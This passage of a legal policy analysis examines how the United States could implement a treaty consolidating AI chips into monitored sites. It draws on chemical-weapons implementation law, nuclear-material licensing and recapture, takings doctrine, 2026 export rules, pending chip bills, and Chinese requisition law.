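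A chip treaty would probably satisfy Thomas and Alito for the most part. Alito accepted that controlling real chemical weapons is a matter of great international concern, and controlling training runs that could endanger people in other countries is arguably one too. The argument is weaker for a 20-chip cluster in a university basement that no foreigner uses. The more a statute covered small owners, the more it would resemble the attempt to treat Bond's revenge as an international offence.

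Congress has a much better source of power over chips, however, in its authority to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. The government usually defends its criminal laws on that ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) points out that prosecutors in Bond's case had given up the commerce argument in the trial court, so the question was not before the justices. The argument might have succeeded. Before the decision, Opinio Juris' *Seven Observations About the Oral Argument in Bond* (2013) noted that Bond had bought one of her two chemicals on Amazon and spread both on a car, which the law treats as an instrument of interstate commerce.

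Most advanced accelerators come from abroad, companies sell them across state lines, and the example firm rents them over the internet to customers nationwide. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) that Congress could ban even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing as a whole affects the national market. The same reasoning would cover the university's cluster. The firm could cite the Court's 2012 ruling that the commerce power does not let Congress force people to buy health insurance, and argue that a relocation order forces it to buy space at somebody else's site. But that ruling protected people who had stayed out of the market, and the firm is already in it. Scalia himself called Congress's own powers "quite robust". The dispute over *Holland* therefore matters little for chips, as long as the law states that Congress is also using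 its commerce power.

### The Senate's conditions and the 1998 Act

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention 74 to 26 on April 24, 1997, five days before it took effect. The Convention does not permit reservations to its articles, so the senators attached 28 conditions for the president to observe. One required an appropriation for any payment under the Convention. Others barred sending chemical samples abroad for analysis and required a warrant whenever an owner refused an inspection. The Senate also declared that nothing in the Convention requires or authorizes action that the Constitution prohibits.

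Senators would probably demand similar promises for chips, and some would conflict with the MIRI draft treaty, under which a state that withdraws may have to send its covered clusters abroad, to a place the Executive Council approves. The Senate refused to let chemical samples go to foreign laboratories, so it is unlikely to let 100,000 accelerators leave the country.

Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* as part of a large spending law that October, almost 18 months after the Convention took effect. President Bill Clinton divided the work among federal agencies in *Executive Order 13128* (1999) the following June. The Convention required members to declare their relevant chemical plants within 30 days, but American companies did not start filing declarations until 2000. The draft chip treaty allows 120 days for everything, including physically moving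 the chips. The United States could meet that deadline only if Congress passed an implementing statute and the agencies wrote their rules before the president ratified the treaty.

#### Who runs the system

Under the Act, the State Department is the United States National Authority and deals with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects member states. The Commerce Department writes the rules for industry. Companies that produce, process or consume listed chemicals above set quantities must report what they handled and let officials check their records.

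A chip law could easily adopt this division, since Commerce already licenses exports of advanced chips. The law should name one official to sign every order to an owner. Judge Woolsey found that the wrong official had signed Roosevelt's gold orders, and that mistake would be easy to repeat in a chip program with three agencies and an international body.

#### Inspections and warrants

The U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections* allows foreign inspectors to enter an American plant only with the National Authority's authorization. An FBI agent accompanies them, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not join them, so that a treaty visit does not become a general search for violations of other laws. Inspectors have no general right to see financial, pricing, personnel or research data.

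If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. A judge can issue one without evidence of wrongdoing if the inspection follows a neutral plan. The Convention also lets a country request a challenge inspection of another country that it accuses of violating it. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause. No country requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

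Congress could not simply exempt data centers from these rules. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court identified only four industries as so closely regulated that officials may inspect them without a warrant: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car junkyard.

The 1998 model would suit chip inspection poorly in two ways. First, evidence of a hidden cluster might come from a satellite or a spy, and the government might be unwilling to show it to an ordinary magistrate. A chip statute could send such requests to judges with security clearance. Second, a warrant normally covers a visit, whereas the draft treaty would have inspectors watch the chips continuously. Permanent cameras would fit better as a condition of an operating permit, much as nuclear operators accept inspection as a condition of their licences. But section 102 of the 1998 Act forbids the government,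 for any purpose related to the Convention, to make anyone waive a constitutional right in return for a contract or benefit. If Congress copied that section into a chip statute, owners could use it to challenge such permits.

The Act also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. That exception might be hard to leave out of a similar law for AI chips, because the Pentagon will have them too. But the Chinese legislature could copy it, and an agreement built on mutual inspection would fail if either country refused many inspections.

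#### Trade secrets and the government's liability

Congress allowed a company to sue the United States for a taking if a foreign inspector steals its secrets. The government cannot plead sovereign immunity, the rule that normally protects a state from lawsuits. The statute also treats anything an OPCW inspector does under color of the Convention as an act of the United States for a public purpose. In the gold and steel cases, owners risked having no claim if the official who took their property lacked authority. This provision removes most of that risk, and a chip statute should repeat it for the Coalition Technical Body.

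The rest of the liability section fits chips less well. An owner must give notice a year before suing in the Court of Federal Claims, so that the State Department can first seek redress through diplomacy. A year's wait does little harm in a dispute over a stolen formula, but a chip owner needs the money to buy replacements. Local federal courts can hear claims of up to $10,000, which is less than the price of one accelerator. The Act also requires the owner to show first that an inspector disclosed or took confidential information, which makes no sense for a claim about hardware.

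Congress also authorized the attorney general to sue a foreign country that refuses to reimburse the United States for damage its national did as an inspector. The inspector faces sanctions for at least ten years, including an asset freeze, and the State Department must deny visas even to the spouses and minor children of some offenders. The president may waive the sanctions on countries but not those on individuals. China could pass the same law for American inspectors who visit its data centers, and few engineers would take the job on those terms. An insurance fund financed by the treaty's members would protect owners without driving inspectors away.

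A chip inspector could do more damage than a chemical inspector by exposing confidential information. Model weights, the numbers a company produces by training a model, may be worth more than the machines that hold them, and the company's servers also hold its customers' data. A chip inspection statute should therefore define confidential information to include weights, training methods and customer workloads, and let the company encrypt whatever inspectors don't need to see.

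#### Forfeiture and destruction

A person who knowingly makes, keeps or uses a chemical weapon can go to prison for any term of years, or be sentenced to death if someone dies. A convicted offender also forfeits the weapon and any other property, including land, that a person involved in the offence owned, possessed or used. The attorney general arranges for seized weapons to be destroyed, and the offender must repay the government's costs of seizing, moving and destroying them.

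The owner gets no compensation, but here the owner is a criminal who has lost an illegal weapon. The 1998 Act has no procedure for collecting lawful goods from a company that has done nothing wrong, because chemical companies could keep their plants and report on them. The Act is a good model for registering and inspecting chips, but Congress would have to write new provisions for moving or taking them.

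### Covered chips and later changes to the list

The first clause would define a covered chip by its measured performance and memory, and a covered cluster by a threshold, such as more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The Commerce Secretary would publish a list of chip models so owners could look theirs up. A precise definition is also the best protection against a court reading the law narrowly, as the Supreme Court read the chemical weapons statute in *Bond*.

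Scher and colleagues expect that negotiators may alter the thresholds for training runs after the agreement takes effect, and the limit on clusters could also change as researchers learn to do more with fewer chips. *NRDC v. EPA*, a 2006 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, shows why it would be risky for a statute to define covered clusters as whatever the treaty's governing bodies decide from time to time.

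The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries had to stop making it by 2005, except for critical uses that the treaty's members approved. The members decided how much the United States could use and said that users should draw on existing stocks before anyone made more. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for allowing more new production than those decisions permitted. Congress had told the EPA to allow critical uses only to the extent the Protocol did.

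The court still ruled that the members' decisions were not law that a judge could enforce. The Senate had ratified the Protocol and Congress had implemented it, but neither had approved the later decisions. Treating them as binding would mean that Congress had handed lawmaking to an international body, which the court thought would raise serious constitutional problems. It regarded the decisions as political commitments that states enforce through negotiation.

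If the Executive Council cut the limit from 16 chips to 8, the United States would be obligated to the other members to comply, but the owner of a 12-chip cluster in Ohio would have no duty to comply until an American official acted under an American statute. The chip law should therefore let the Commerce Secretary adopt a new limit by regulation, after independently deciding that it is justified. Congress could set a floor, say eight chips, and require a new statute to go below it. That would show judges that Congress had considered how far the power reached.

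*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that agencies will need new authority from Congress to control AI, and that normal rulemaking may be too slow to keep up with the technology. The statute could let the Secretary put a new limit into force immediately and take public comments afterwards, with the limit expiring after a year unless he confirms it. Congress could require enough notice to pass a law blocking the change, but it could not give one chamber a veto, because the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in 1983.

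### Registration, the three orders and title

Owners of covered clusters and their landlords would both have to register the chips, much as gold owners and their banks had to report gold in 1933. Registration needs its own deadline, well before any chips move. If the whole process began only when the treaty took effect, the firm might have 30 days to register, the Secretary 15 days to issue orders, and the Technical Body 14 days to approve the transfers. That would leave 61 days to move up to 100,000 chips, or more than 1,600 a day. If owners registered before ratification, the firm would get most of that time back.

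The law should then authorize each of the three orders in so many words, with its own trigger.

| Order | When the Secretary may issue it | Who holds title | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | A covered cluster is outside an approved site, and an approved site has room for it | The owner | On the date in the order, after at least 30 days' notice |
| Surrender | The owner asks for it, no approved site has room, or the owner has ignored a relocation order | The United States, once it has paid the first installment | When the money reaches the owner or the court |
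| Destruction | The chips are beyond repair, or Congress has approved the destruction of a stated class of chips | The United States, from collection until destruction | After an automatic pause for court review |

Relocation would come first because it costs the public least and lets the owner keep the most. The law should also guarantee owners freedoms, such as a choice among approved sites, that would help the government argue that it had taken nothing. An owner who would rather have cash could ask the government to buy the chips.

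A surrender order needs a rule for lenders' claims on the chips, because some cloud companies have borrowed heavily with their accelerators as collateral. Title should pass to the government free of those claims, and lenders should be paid out of the compensation before the owner. Without that rule, a lender could hold up a transfer that the owner was willing to make.

### The price, the tribunal and the appropriation

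The statute needs a valuation formula that excludes the treaty's effect on prices. A simple one would take the market price on the day before the announcement and reduce it by 20% for each year before surrender. If the example firm surrendered its chips 120 days after the announcement, it would receive about $2.79 billion of the original $3 billion.

The government would pay 75% on delivery, or about $2.1 billion, and an owner who thought the formula too low could still sue for the rest. Large claims could go to the Court of Federal Claims without the one-year wait. For a university with 40 accelerators, a small claims commission that decides on written evidence within 90 days would be much more useful, as long as a court could review its decisions.

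Congress should appropriate the money in the same law. A clause could stop any surrender order from taking effect until the Secretary certifies that the fund covers his estimate of the price. That would slow the program if Congress provided too little, but it would prevent the government from taking $10 billion worth of chips when the fund holds only $2 billion. The simplest rule is to pay the same price for destruction as for surrender, because a lower price would give officials a reason to order destruction when they needed only possession.

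### Court review, penalties and state law

The law should let owners sue as soon as they receive an order, but a lawsuit should not automatically suspend the order. An owner could have 14 days to file in a single court, such as the federal appeals court in Washington, which would have 30 days to rule. The court could suspend an order if the owner would probably win and money could not repair the harm. Congress went further in 1942, when it sent all challenges to wartime price controls to one special court and forbade it to suspend the controls while a case was pending. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Because destruction cannot be reversed, orders to destroy chips should wait for the court's decision, while officials keep the chips sealed and switched off.

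Penalties have to grow with the size of the cluster. The 1998 Act's civil penalty is at most $100,000 per violation. If a court treated the example firm's refusal as one violation, the firm would pay about the price of three accelerators. If each chip counted as a violation, the penalty would be $10 billion, which a court might reject as an excessive fine. A penalty of up to twice the value of the hidden chips, as in the Treasury's 1933 gold order, would deter both a small laboratory and a large cloud company. Only people who knowingly hide chips or run banned training should face prison. Forfeiture should cover only the chips involved in the offence. Under the wording of the 1998 Act, a company could lose all its property because of one manager's crime, and the government would then owe nothing for chips that it would otherwise have to buy.

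The law also has to specify which state laws it overrides. *Medellín* held that a president cannot override state law based on a treaty that Congress has not implemented. A county could refuse permission for a new monitored site, and a state could ban large data centers or sue the firm for breaking a contract with a local hospital while its servers were being moved. An express clause could override zoning and contract rules that conflict with an order, and protect the firm from customers' claims for the downtime. Safety, electrical and employment laws could stay in force.

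### If the treaty ends

Presidents have withdrawn the United States from treaties without asking Congress, but a president cannot repeal a statute. If the chip treaty collapsed, the orders would remain law until Congress changed them, and the firm might still have to keep its accelerators in a monitored site. The statute should therefore end the orders a fixed time after the treaty ends, perhaps 90 days, and require the government to pay for returning the accelerators.

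The former owner of surrendered chips could have the first right to buy them back at their current value. The firm should not have to return its original $2.79 billion, because by then the chips might be worth a tenth of that.

A promise to return chips would conflict with the draft treaty if the United States withdrew while the coalition continued, because the draft would then require the United States to send the chips abroad or disable them. Congress would have to choose in advance how to handle this. It could limit the right of return to cases where the treaty had ended for everyone, and pay owners the surrender price if the United States left alone. Or it could promise the return in every case, and the other members would then know that an American withdrawal would release all the chips at once.

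## Nuclear material licences and conditions agreed in advance

A statute on the chemical weapons model would place new duties on companies that had already bought their chips. US nuclear law set its conditions before companies could own the material. Congress first gave the government title to all the material that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Eighteen years later, Congress let companies own that material but kept the power to take it back, and companies that buy reactor fuel today accept that condition. The example firm bought its 100,000 accelerators without such a condition, but Congress could still attach one to chips not yet sold.

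### Government title to nuclear fuel, 1946–1964

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made all fissionable material in the United States the property of a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The term covered plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material that the Commission determined could release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. The Act itself transferred title without requiring delivery, and the Commission could let a former owner keep the material in place. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became illegal to possess or transfer fissionable material without the Commission's permission.

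The Act promised just compensation to owners, including those whose material the Commission later classed as fissionable. Compensation cost little because the wartime bomb program had made nearly all the material and the government already held it. The same method would cost far more for chips. At the example firm's $30,000 per chip, the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips would cost about $606 billion, and American companies own a large share of them.

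The Commission could distribute its material to researchers, hospitals and licensed users, but it could not give any one applicant enough to make a bomb. It had to recall the material from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used it in a way they had not disclosed in their application.

In 1954 Congress let companies build and run reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel, which the new Act called special nuclear material. A 1964 law, *Public Law 88-489*, ended mandatory government ownership. President Lyndon Johnson, in his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), called such ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The Atomic Energy Commission could keep leasing fuel to power reactors until the end of 1970, and existing leases had to end by June 30, 1973.

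Congress gave up title to the material but kept control by requiring a licence to own, hold or transfer it. One stated purpose of the 1964 law was to preserve the government's ability to "enter into and enforce agreements with nations" on nuclear materials and weapons. A similar statement in a chip statute would supply the link to treaties that the Defense Production Act lacks.

### The power to recapture

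Section 108 of the 1954 Act, *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, applies when Congress "declares that a state of war or national emergency exists". The Commission may then recapture special nuclear material if it finds this "necessary to the common defense and security", and may enter plants and run them. "Just compensation" must be paid for any damages caused by the recapture or by the government's operation of a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor licensing in 1975, repeats the power in its own rule, *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency*.

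Only Congress can trigger this power. A presidential emergency declaration under IEEPA, the main sanctions law, would not satisfy the wording. Congress now leaves most emergencies to presidents and rarely declares war, so officials have had little chance to use the clause. Copying the clause into a chip statute would be of little use for a treaty signed in peacetime.

The payment terms are also unusual. "Any damages caused by the recapture" might include the revenue a reactor loses while it waits for new fuel, which the ordinary rule on just compensation excludes. But the section on *Just compensation for requisitioned property* lists section 108 alongside the Act's ordinary requisition powers and refers to payment for the property taken, which supports a narrower reading. A cloud company that lost customers along with its accelerators would press for the broader reading, so a chip statute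 should specify whether compensation covers lost revenue. The same section lets an owner who thinks the regulator's figure is too low take 75% of it and sue for the rest in the Court of Federal Claims or a local federal court. The local option would help a university with a small cluster.

As enacted in 1954, section 108 covered only material that the Commission had distributed. Congress removed that limit in 1959, so the power now also covers fuel that companies make or buy from each other. *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, makes every licence subject to the recapture right and to the Act's other provisions "now or hereafter in effect". Later laws and regulations can change a licence's terms.

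Two other powers would be more useful to a government collecting chips. Section 55, *Acquisition of special nuclear material; payments; just compensation*, lets the Commission "take, requisition, condemn, or otherwise acquire" any special nuclear material when it considers this necessary to carry out the Act. The Commission must pay just compensation, but it can use the power without a war or emergency. Congress wrote this version in the same 1964 law that allowed private title to the material. A chip statute should copy this text, which allows the government to requisition one dangerous commodity.

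Under section 186 of the Act, the Commission may also retake a licensee's material as soon as it revokes the licence. In cases of "extreme importance" to defense or public safety, it may act before following the usual procedures. Section 186 provides for payment for the use of a plant but not for the material. That made sense in 1954, when the government owned the material. It is much less clear whether a company that now owns its fuel could claim its value, and a chip statute that used the same wording would invite the same dispute.

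### A licence for new chips

| Stage | Nuclear law | Equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Nobody may transfer or receive the material without a licence | The seller registers serial numbers, buyer and delivery address |
| Possession | Nobody may own or hold it without a licence | A licence above a set number of chips, naming the site |
| Recapture | In a declared war or emergency, after revocation, or by requisition with payment | When a treaty in force requires it, at a price in the licence |
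| Export | International safeguards, and US consent before a transfer to a third country, for certain reactor components | Regular location reports, consent to resale, and return if the owner breaks the terms |

Suppose Congress passes such a law and the example firm orders 20,000 new accelerators. The seller would register them before shipping, and the firm would need a possession licence because its order is far above the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. The licence would state when the government may recapture the chips and what it will pay. If the government paid the purchase price less 20% for each year of use, recapture after 18 months would cost it $21,000 a chip, or $420 million in all. The 1964 law is a rough precedent for agreeing a price in advance, because it let the Commission promise to buy back unused fuel at no more than its own current selling price.

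An agreed price would also help lenders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can consent to a lender's claim on a reactor or its fuel, with the lender's rights subject to the Commission's rules. A bank that accepted AI chips as collateral would know from the licence that the chips might have to move and how much the government would pay.

Exports need a different approach because American courts may be unable to make a foreign owner return the chips. An American supplier could keep title to the chips and lease them, as the Commission did with reactor fuel. The government could then order the supplier to end the lease, and a customer who kept the chips would be holding someone else's property.

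### Chips that companies already own

Licensing future sales would change the stock of chips slowly. If the example firm replaces a fifth of its 100,000 accelerators each year, 40,000 would carry a recapture clause after two years, and all of them after five. That is too slow for a treaty that allows 120 days for consolidation. Buyers would also rush to order before the law took effect, and old chips without the clause would sell at a premium.

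Congress could narrow the gap by applying the clause to resales, so that anyone who bought the firm's used chips would be bound by the new terms. The firm might object that this lowers the chips' resale price. The 1979 eagle-feather ruling suggests the firm would lose, since it could still keep and use the chips.

If a firm keeps its chips, there is no sale at which it could accept the terms, so Congress would have to impose them. The courts' reaction would depend on the terms. Registration and safety rules would probably survive a court challenge. ELR's *Atlas Corp. v. United States* (1990) summarizes a case about companies that had produced uranium under government contracts since the 1940s. In 1978 Congress required producers to stabilize their piles of radioactive waste, and regulators made this a condition of their licences. The Federal Circuit held that the condition was not a taking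 and that the companies could not recover their costs.

In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, the owners of a plant for reprocessing used reactor fuel sought $500 million because regulators had not granted them a licence to operate it. They lost on appeal in 1988. The Justice Department argued that the regulators had acted within their mandate under the Atomic Energy Act. The case would help the government against a company that bought chips after a licensing law passed and then failed to get a licence. It is a poor precedent against the example firm, because the owners knew when they built the plant that they would need permission.

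In *United Nuclear Corporation v. The United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit found a taking after the Interior Department refused to approve a company's uranium mine on Navajo land without the tribe's consent. The company had already leased the land and paid for exploration when officials added that condition. A firm would see a new condition that made its AI accelerators unusable in much the same way.

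Congress could also pay owners to accept the clause. The 1964 law guaranteed a purchase price for plutonium from certain reactors until 1971. A similar floor price for old accelerators, open only to owners who accept recapture, would appeal to companies that fear falling prices. But owners could refuse, and those who most wanted to keep their chips would be the least likely to sign.

### Conditions that a licence may carry

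The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits the government's power to demand that people give up a constitutional right in return for a permit or benefit. Here the right is compensation when the government takes property, and the Supreme Court has been more willing to let owners trade it away in some markets than in others.

The government's strongest precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit research that it regarded as trade secrets. The agency could use the research to judge rivals' applications and disclose some of it to the public. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law promised companies that they could protect such data, and the Court held that breaking that promise could be a taking. After September 1978, companies could see from the law how the agency might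 use their data. The Court said that choosing to submit data on those terms, in exchange for the advantages of registration, could "hardly be called a taking".

On that reasoning, a buyer who knows about a recapture clause and orders the chips anyway has little ground to object. The government would still have to show that the clause is rationally connected to a legitimate aim, but that would be easy.

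Three years later the Court limited the argument. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The state would allow it only if they let the public walk along their beach, on the ground that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Court held, 5–4, that a permit condition needs an "essential nexus" with the problem that would justify refusing the permit. This condition failed because a path along the beach would not restore the view from the road. The Court also refused to treat the right to build on one's own land as a benefit like pesticide registration.

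*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a requirement of "rough proportionality" between what a government demands in return for a permit and the effects of the proposed project. Florence Dolan wanted to nearly double the size of her plumbing supply store in Oregon, and the city asked for about a tenth of her land for flood control and a bicycle path. The Court found that the city had not shown that its demand met this requirement.

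In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court applied both tests to demands for money and to cases where officials refuse a permit because the owner won't accept a condition. A Florida landowner had declined to pay for work on public wetlands miles away. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) concerned a California man who had to pay $23,420 for roads before he could put up a prefabricated home. The Court unanimously held that conditions imposed by legislatures are not exempt from the tests. It left open whether a fee that applies to a whole class of properties must match the effects of each property.

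All four cases involved permits to use land, and it is uncertain whether judges would apply the same tests to a licence for machines. If they did, a recapture clause should pass the test of connection, because the licence and the clause would have the same purpose of keeping dangerous computing under inspection. A licence that required the firm to give a tenth of its computing time to government researchers would probably fail that test. Recapturing 20,000 chips because the firm filed a report late would be hard to justify as proportionate. Under *Koontz* and *Sheetz*, Congress also could not charge licensees for the construction of monitored sites without showing that the charge bears some relation to their own chips.

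The firm's strongest authority is *Horne*, the raisin case, in which the Court refused to treat ordinary sales as a privilege and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous chemicals. The firm would say that AI chips are ordinary goods that companies have bought and sold freely for years, and that most of them run advertising, weather models and medical software. The government would reply that enough chips together can train a system that endangers the public. That argument is persuasive for a site with 10,000 chips but weak for a laboratory with 16, so the licence threshold could decide the case.

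A federal appeals court followed *Horne* in *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023). Copyright law required publishers to give the Library of Congress free copies of their books, even though an author's copyright no longer depended on the deposit. The court held that the government had to pay because the publisher received nothing in exchange. An owner who must accept recapture to keep chips bought years ago is in a similar position, because the licence would give the owner only what they already had.

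Most of these objections apply to a licence that makes owners surrender their chips without payment. Under the nuclear statute, the owner agrees that the government may take the material, and the government agrees to pay. A similar licence for chips would mainly provide clear authority and a quick transfer, and would save Congress little money. The agreed price could still cause trouble. If a shortage pushed the market price of the firm's 18-month-old chips to $27,000 while the licence set the price at $21,000, the firm would lose $120 million on 20,000 chips. It would probably argue that owners cannot waive that much of their protection under the Takings Clause. The government would have a good answer in *Monsanto*, as long as the firm knew the price formula when it bought the chips.

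### The November 2026 export rule

The United States has no register of AI chips held domestically and requires no licence to possess them. Its controls apply mainly to exports. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect that day and extended the controls further into foreign data centers. Earlier rules had restricted sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries.

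A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. Total processing performance is the bureau's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that 12 million units equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. This is about 47 times the threshold in the MIRI draft.

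The rule also applies to hardware already in place. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the operator of a foreign data center must get permission if it starts using installed chips to provide the restricted service. BIS classes such a change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the machines stay on the same rack under the same owner. Data centers that already supply such customers with "significant" computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. BIS made no exception for foreign sites run by American companies. If the example firm rents 1,000 accelerators in Ireland to a Chinese-owned company, it must apply for a licence or end the contract.

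For new exports, the rule resembles the nuclear system of terms known in advance. An exporter that ships without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change to the restricted use would need permission. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exemption requires monthly reports. Those reports are the closest thing to a chip register in current law. The bureau's January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), had already added buyer screening and a volume cap to licences for China.

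Whether BIS had the power to do all this is uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and that it had supported a bill to gain authority over remote access. That bill has not become law. A data center could cite the bureau's past advice, its support for the bill, and the tariff ruling in *Learning Resources* to argue that Congress never gave BIS this power. The challenge would be harder to bring because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

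Even if the rule survives, it only restricts use. The owner of the Irish chips keeps them, may rent them to anyone else, and has no duty to send them back. The rule does not cover accelerators inside the United States.

### Chip bills in Congress

Congress may add to these controls through the annual defense bill. As of November 23, a proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to countries including China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The House had passed its version without a comparable provision, so negotiators would have to decide whether to include the ban. A separate House bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–2 in January.

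The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department license remote use directly, removing much of the doubt about the November rule. Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

Other proposals concern the location of chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify an advanced chip's location before it is exported, starting 180 days after the law passed. Licence holders would also have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering. In November 2026 senators were still seeking a law under which Commerce would track AI chips, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Location checks on exported chips would make a recall condition easier to enforce,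 but none of these bills would create such a condition or require a licence to own chips inside the United States.

### Forfeiture of smuggled chips

Smuggling is the clearest case in which the government can already take chips permanently without paying for them. A 1917 law allows federal officers to seize goods being exported illegally, along with the vehicle carrying them. People convicted of violating the 2018 export control act must also forfeit property they used in the crime or gained from it. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Houston announced guilty pleas by a Texas businessman and his company, who had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia accelerators. Officials had seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash.

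Owners who did nothing wrong can lose their property through forfeiture. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that Michigan owed a woman nothing for taking the family car in which her husband had met a prostitute. Congress gave innocent owners a defense in most civil forfeiture cases in 2000, but it excluded seizures under the 1917 law. If a customer leased 500 of the example firm's accelerators, worth $15 million, and tried to ship them to China, the firm might have to ask officials for leniency to get them back.

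The power depends on an offence and on the goods being within reach. US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but much of its hardware is in Southeast Asia, where American officers would need the local government's cooperation.

A possession licence would greatly extend forfeiture at home, because any unlicensed cluster would become illegal property. Congress could set terms that few owners could meet, wait for the deadline and take the chips without compensation. Courts would probably treat such a scheme as a disguised taking, particularly for chips bought before the law passed. In 1946 Congress avoided this problem by promising compensation to everyone who already owned fissionable material, whether or not the Commission later let them keep it.

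## China's requisition laws and the masks seized in Dali

Judges usually heard the American owners' disputes. In February 2020, the Chinese city of Dali requisitioned a shipment of surgical masks, and officials reversed the decision within four days without any court involvement.

On February 2, 2020, the health bureau of Dali, a city in Yunnan province, served an emergency requisition notice on a logistics company that was moving 598 boxes of masks through the city, Li and Zhang report in *Several sanctioned for mask misallocation* (2020). The shipment was going from Ruili, on the border with Myanmar, to Chongqing, a municipality of 30 million people. Chongqing companies had bought the masks abroad to help their government fight the new coronavirus. Dali had eight confirmed cases and Chongqing had 400.

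According to China Daily, the notice relied on the city's top-level public health alert. Newshub's *Coronavirus Chinese city accused of stealing surgical masks* (2020) reports that Chongqing demanded the masks back and that Dali replied on February 5 that it had already distributed them. The next day the Yunnan government criticized Dali and ordered it to return the masks. Dali then promised to send back 331 boxes and pay 990,000 yuan ($142,000) for the rest, or about 3,700 yuan a box.

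Dali's legal case was weak. Zhuang Deshui, a Peking University specialist in government integrity, said in *City slammed for intercepting mask delivery amid novel coronavirus outbreak* (Wan and Liu, 2020) that under the infectious disease law only the State Council, China's cabinet, could requisition goods across regions, while local governments could requisition only within their own territory. On January 29 the State Council had also told local governments not to intercept key medical supplies for any reason, which weakens any argument that Dali could take the masks because they were in its territory at the time.

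The city dismissed the head of its health bureau on February 6, and another bureau chief received administrative demerits, according to Xinhua's *Official dismissed over mask requisition in SW China* (2020). On February 24 the province's disciplinary authorities punished eight officials. Dali's Communist Party secretary, mayor and deputy mayor lost their posts, and three of the eight worked for the prefecture that oversees the city, according to Xinhua's *Yunnan punishes officials over mask requisition amid epidemic fight* (2020).

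The Dali dispute was resolved faster than the American raisin case, in which the growers waited thirteen years for a result. But the masks were meant for a powerful municipality, and Dali had defied an instruction from Beijing. A cloud company that objected to an order Beijing had approved would have no higher official to turn to.

Local governments can also obstruct each other's supplies when goods are scarce. In the same week, officials in the port city of Qingdao drafted, but never issued, a request for customs to stop masks bound for Shenyang, because Shenyang had held up masks meant for a Qingdao company. A Chinese chip program that relied on local governments would need a similar ban on keeping accelerators in transit.

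### Property rights in the Constitution and the Civil Code

Chinese law distinguishes expropriation (*zhengshou*), which permanently transfers title to the state, from requisition (*zhengyong*), which gives the state temporary use of property that it must return afterwards. In these terms, a surrender order is an expropriation, while a relocation order is at most a requisition.

Article 13 of the Constitution lets the state expropriate or requisition citizens' lawful private property in the public interest and in accordance with law. It requires compensation but does not specify an amount or a deadline. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for violating the Constitution. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, has the power to interpret the Constitution and also passes most statutes. An owner therefore has to rely on the statutes.

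Article 117 of the Civil Code requires "fair and reasonable" compensation for both expropriation and requisition. Article 243 allows expropriation of land, houses and other immovable property, which doesn't include servers. Article 245 allows only requisition of movable goods, and only for urgent needs such as disaster relief or epidemic control. The state must return the goods after use and compensate the owner for the requisition and any damage or loss. NPC Observer's *Legislation*, a list of Chinese statutes, shows no amendment to the Constitution since 2018 or to the Civil Code since its adoption in 2020.

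The Code therefore gives officials no general power to take title to computers. That power would have to come from another statute, because the Legislation Law allows only statutes to govern the expropriation and requisition of non-state property.

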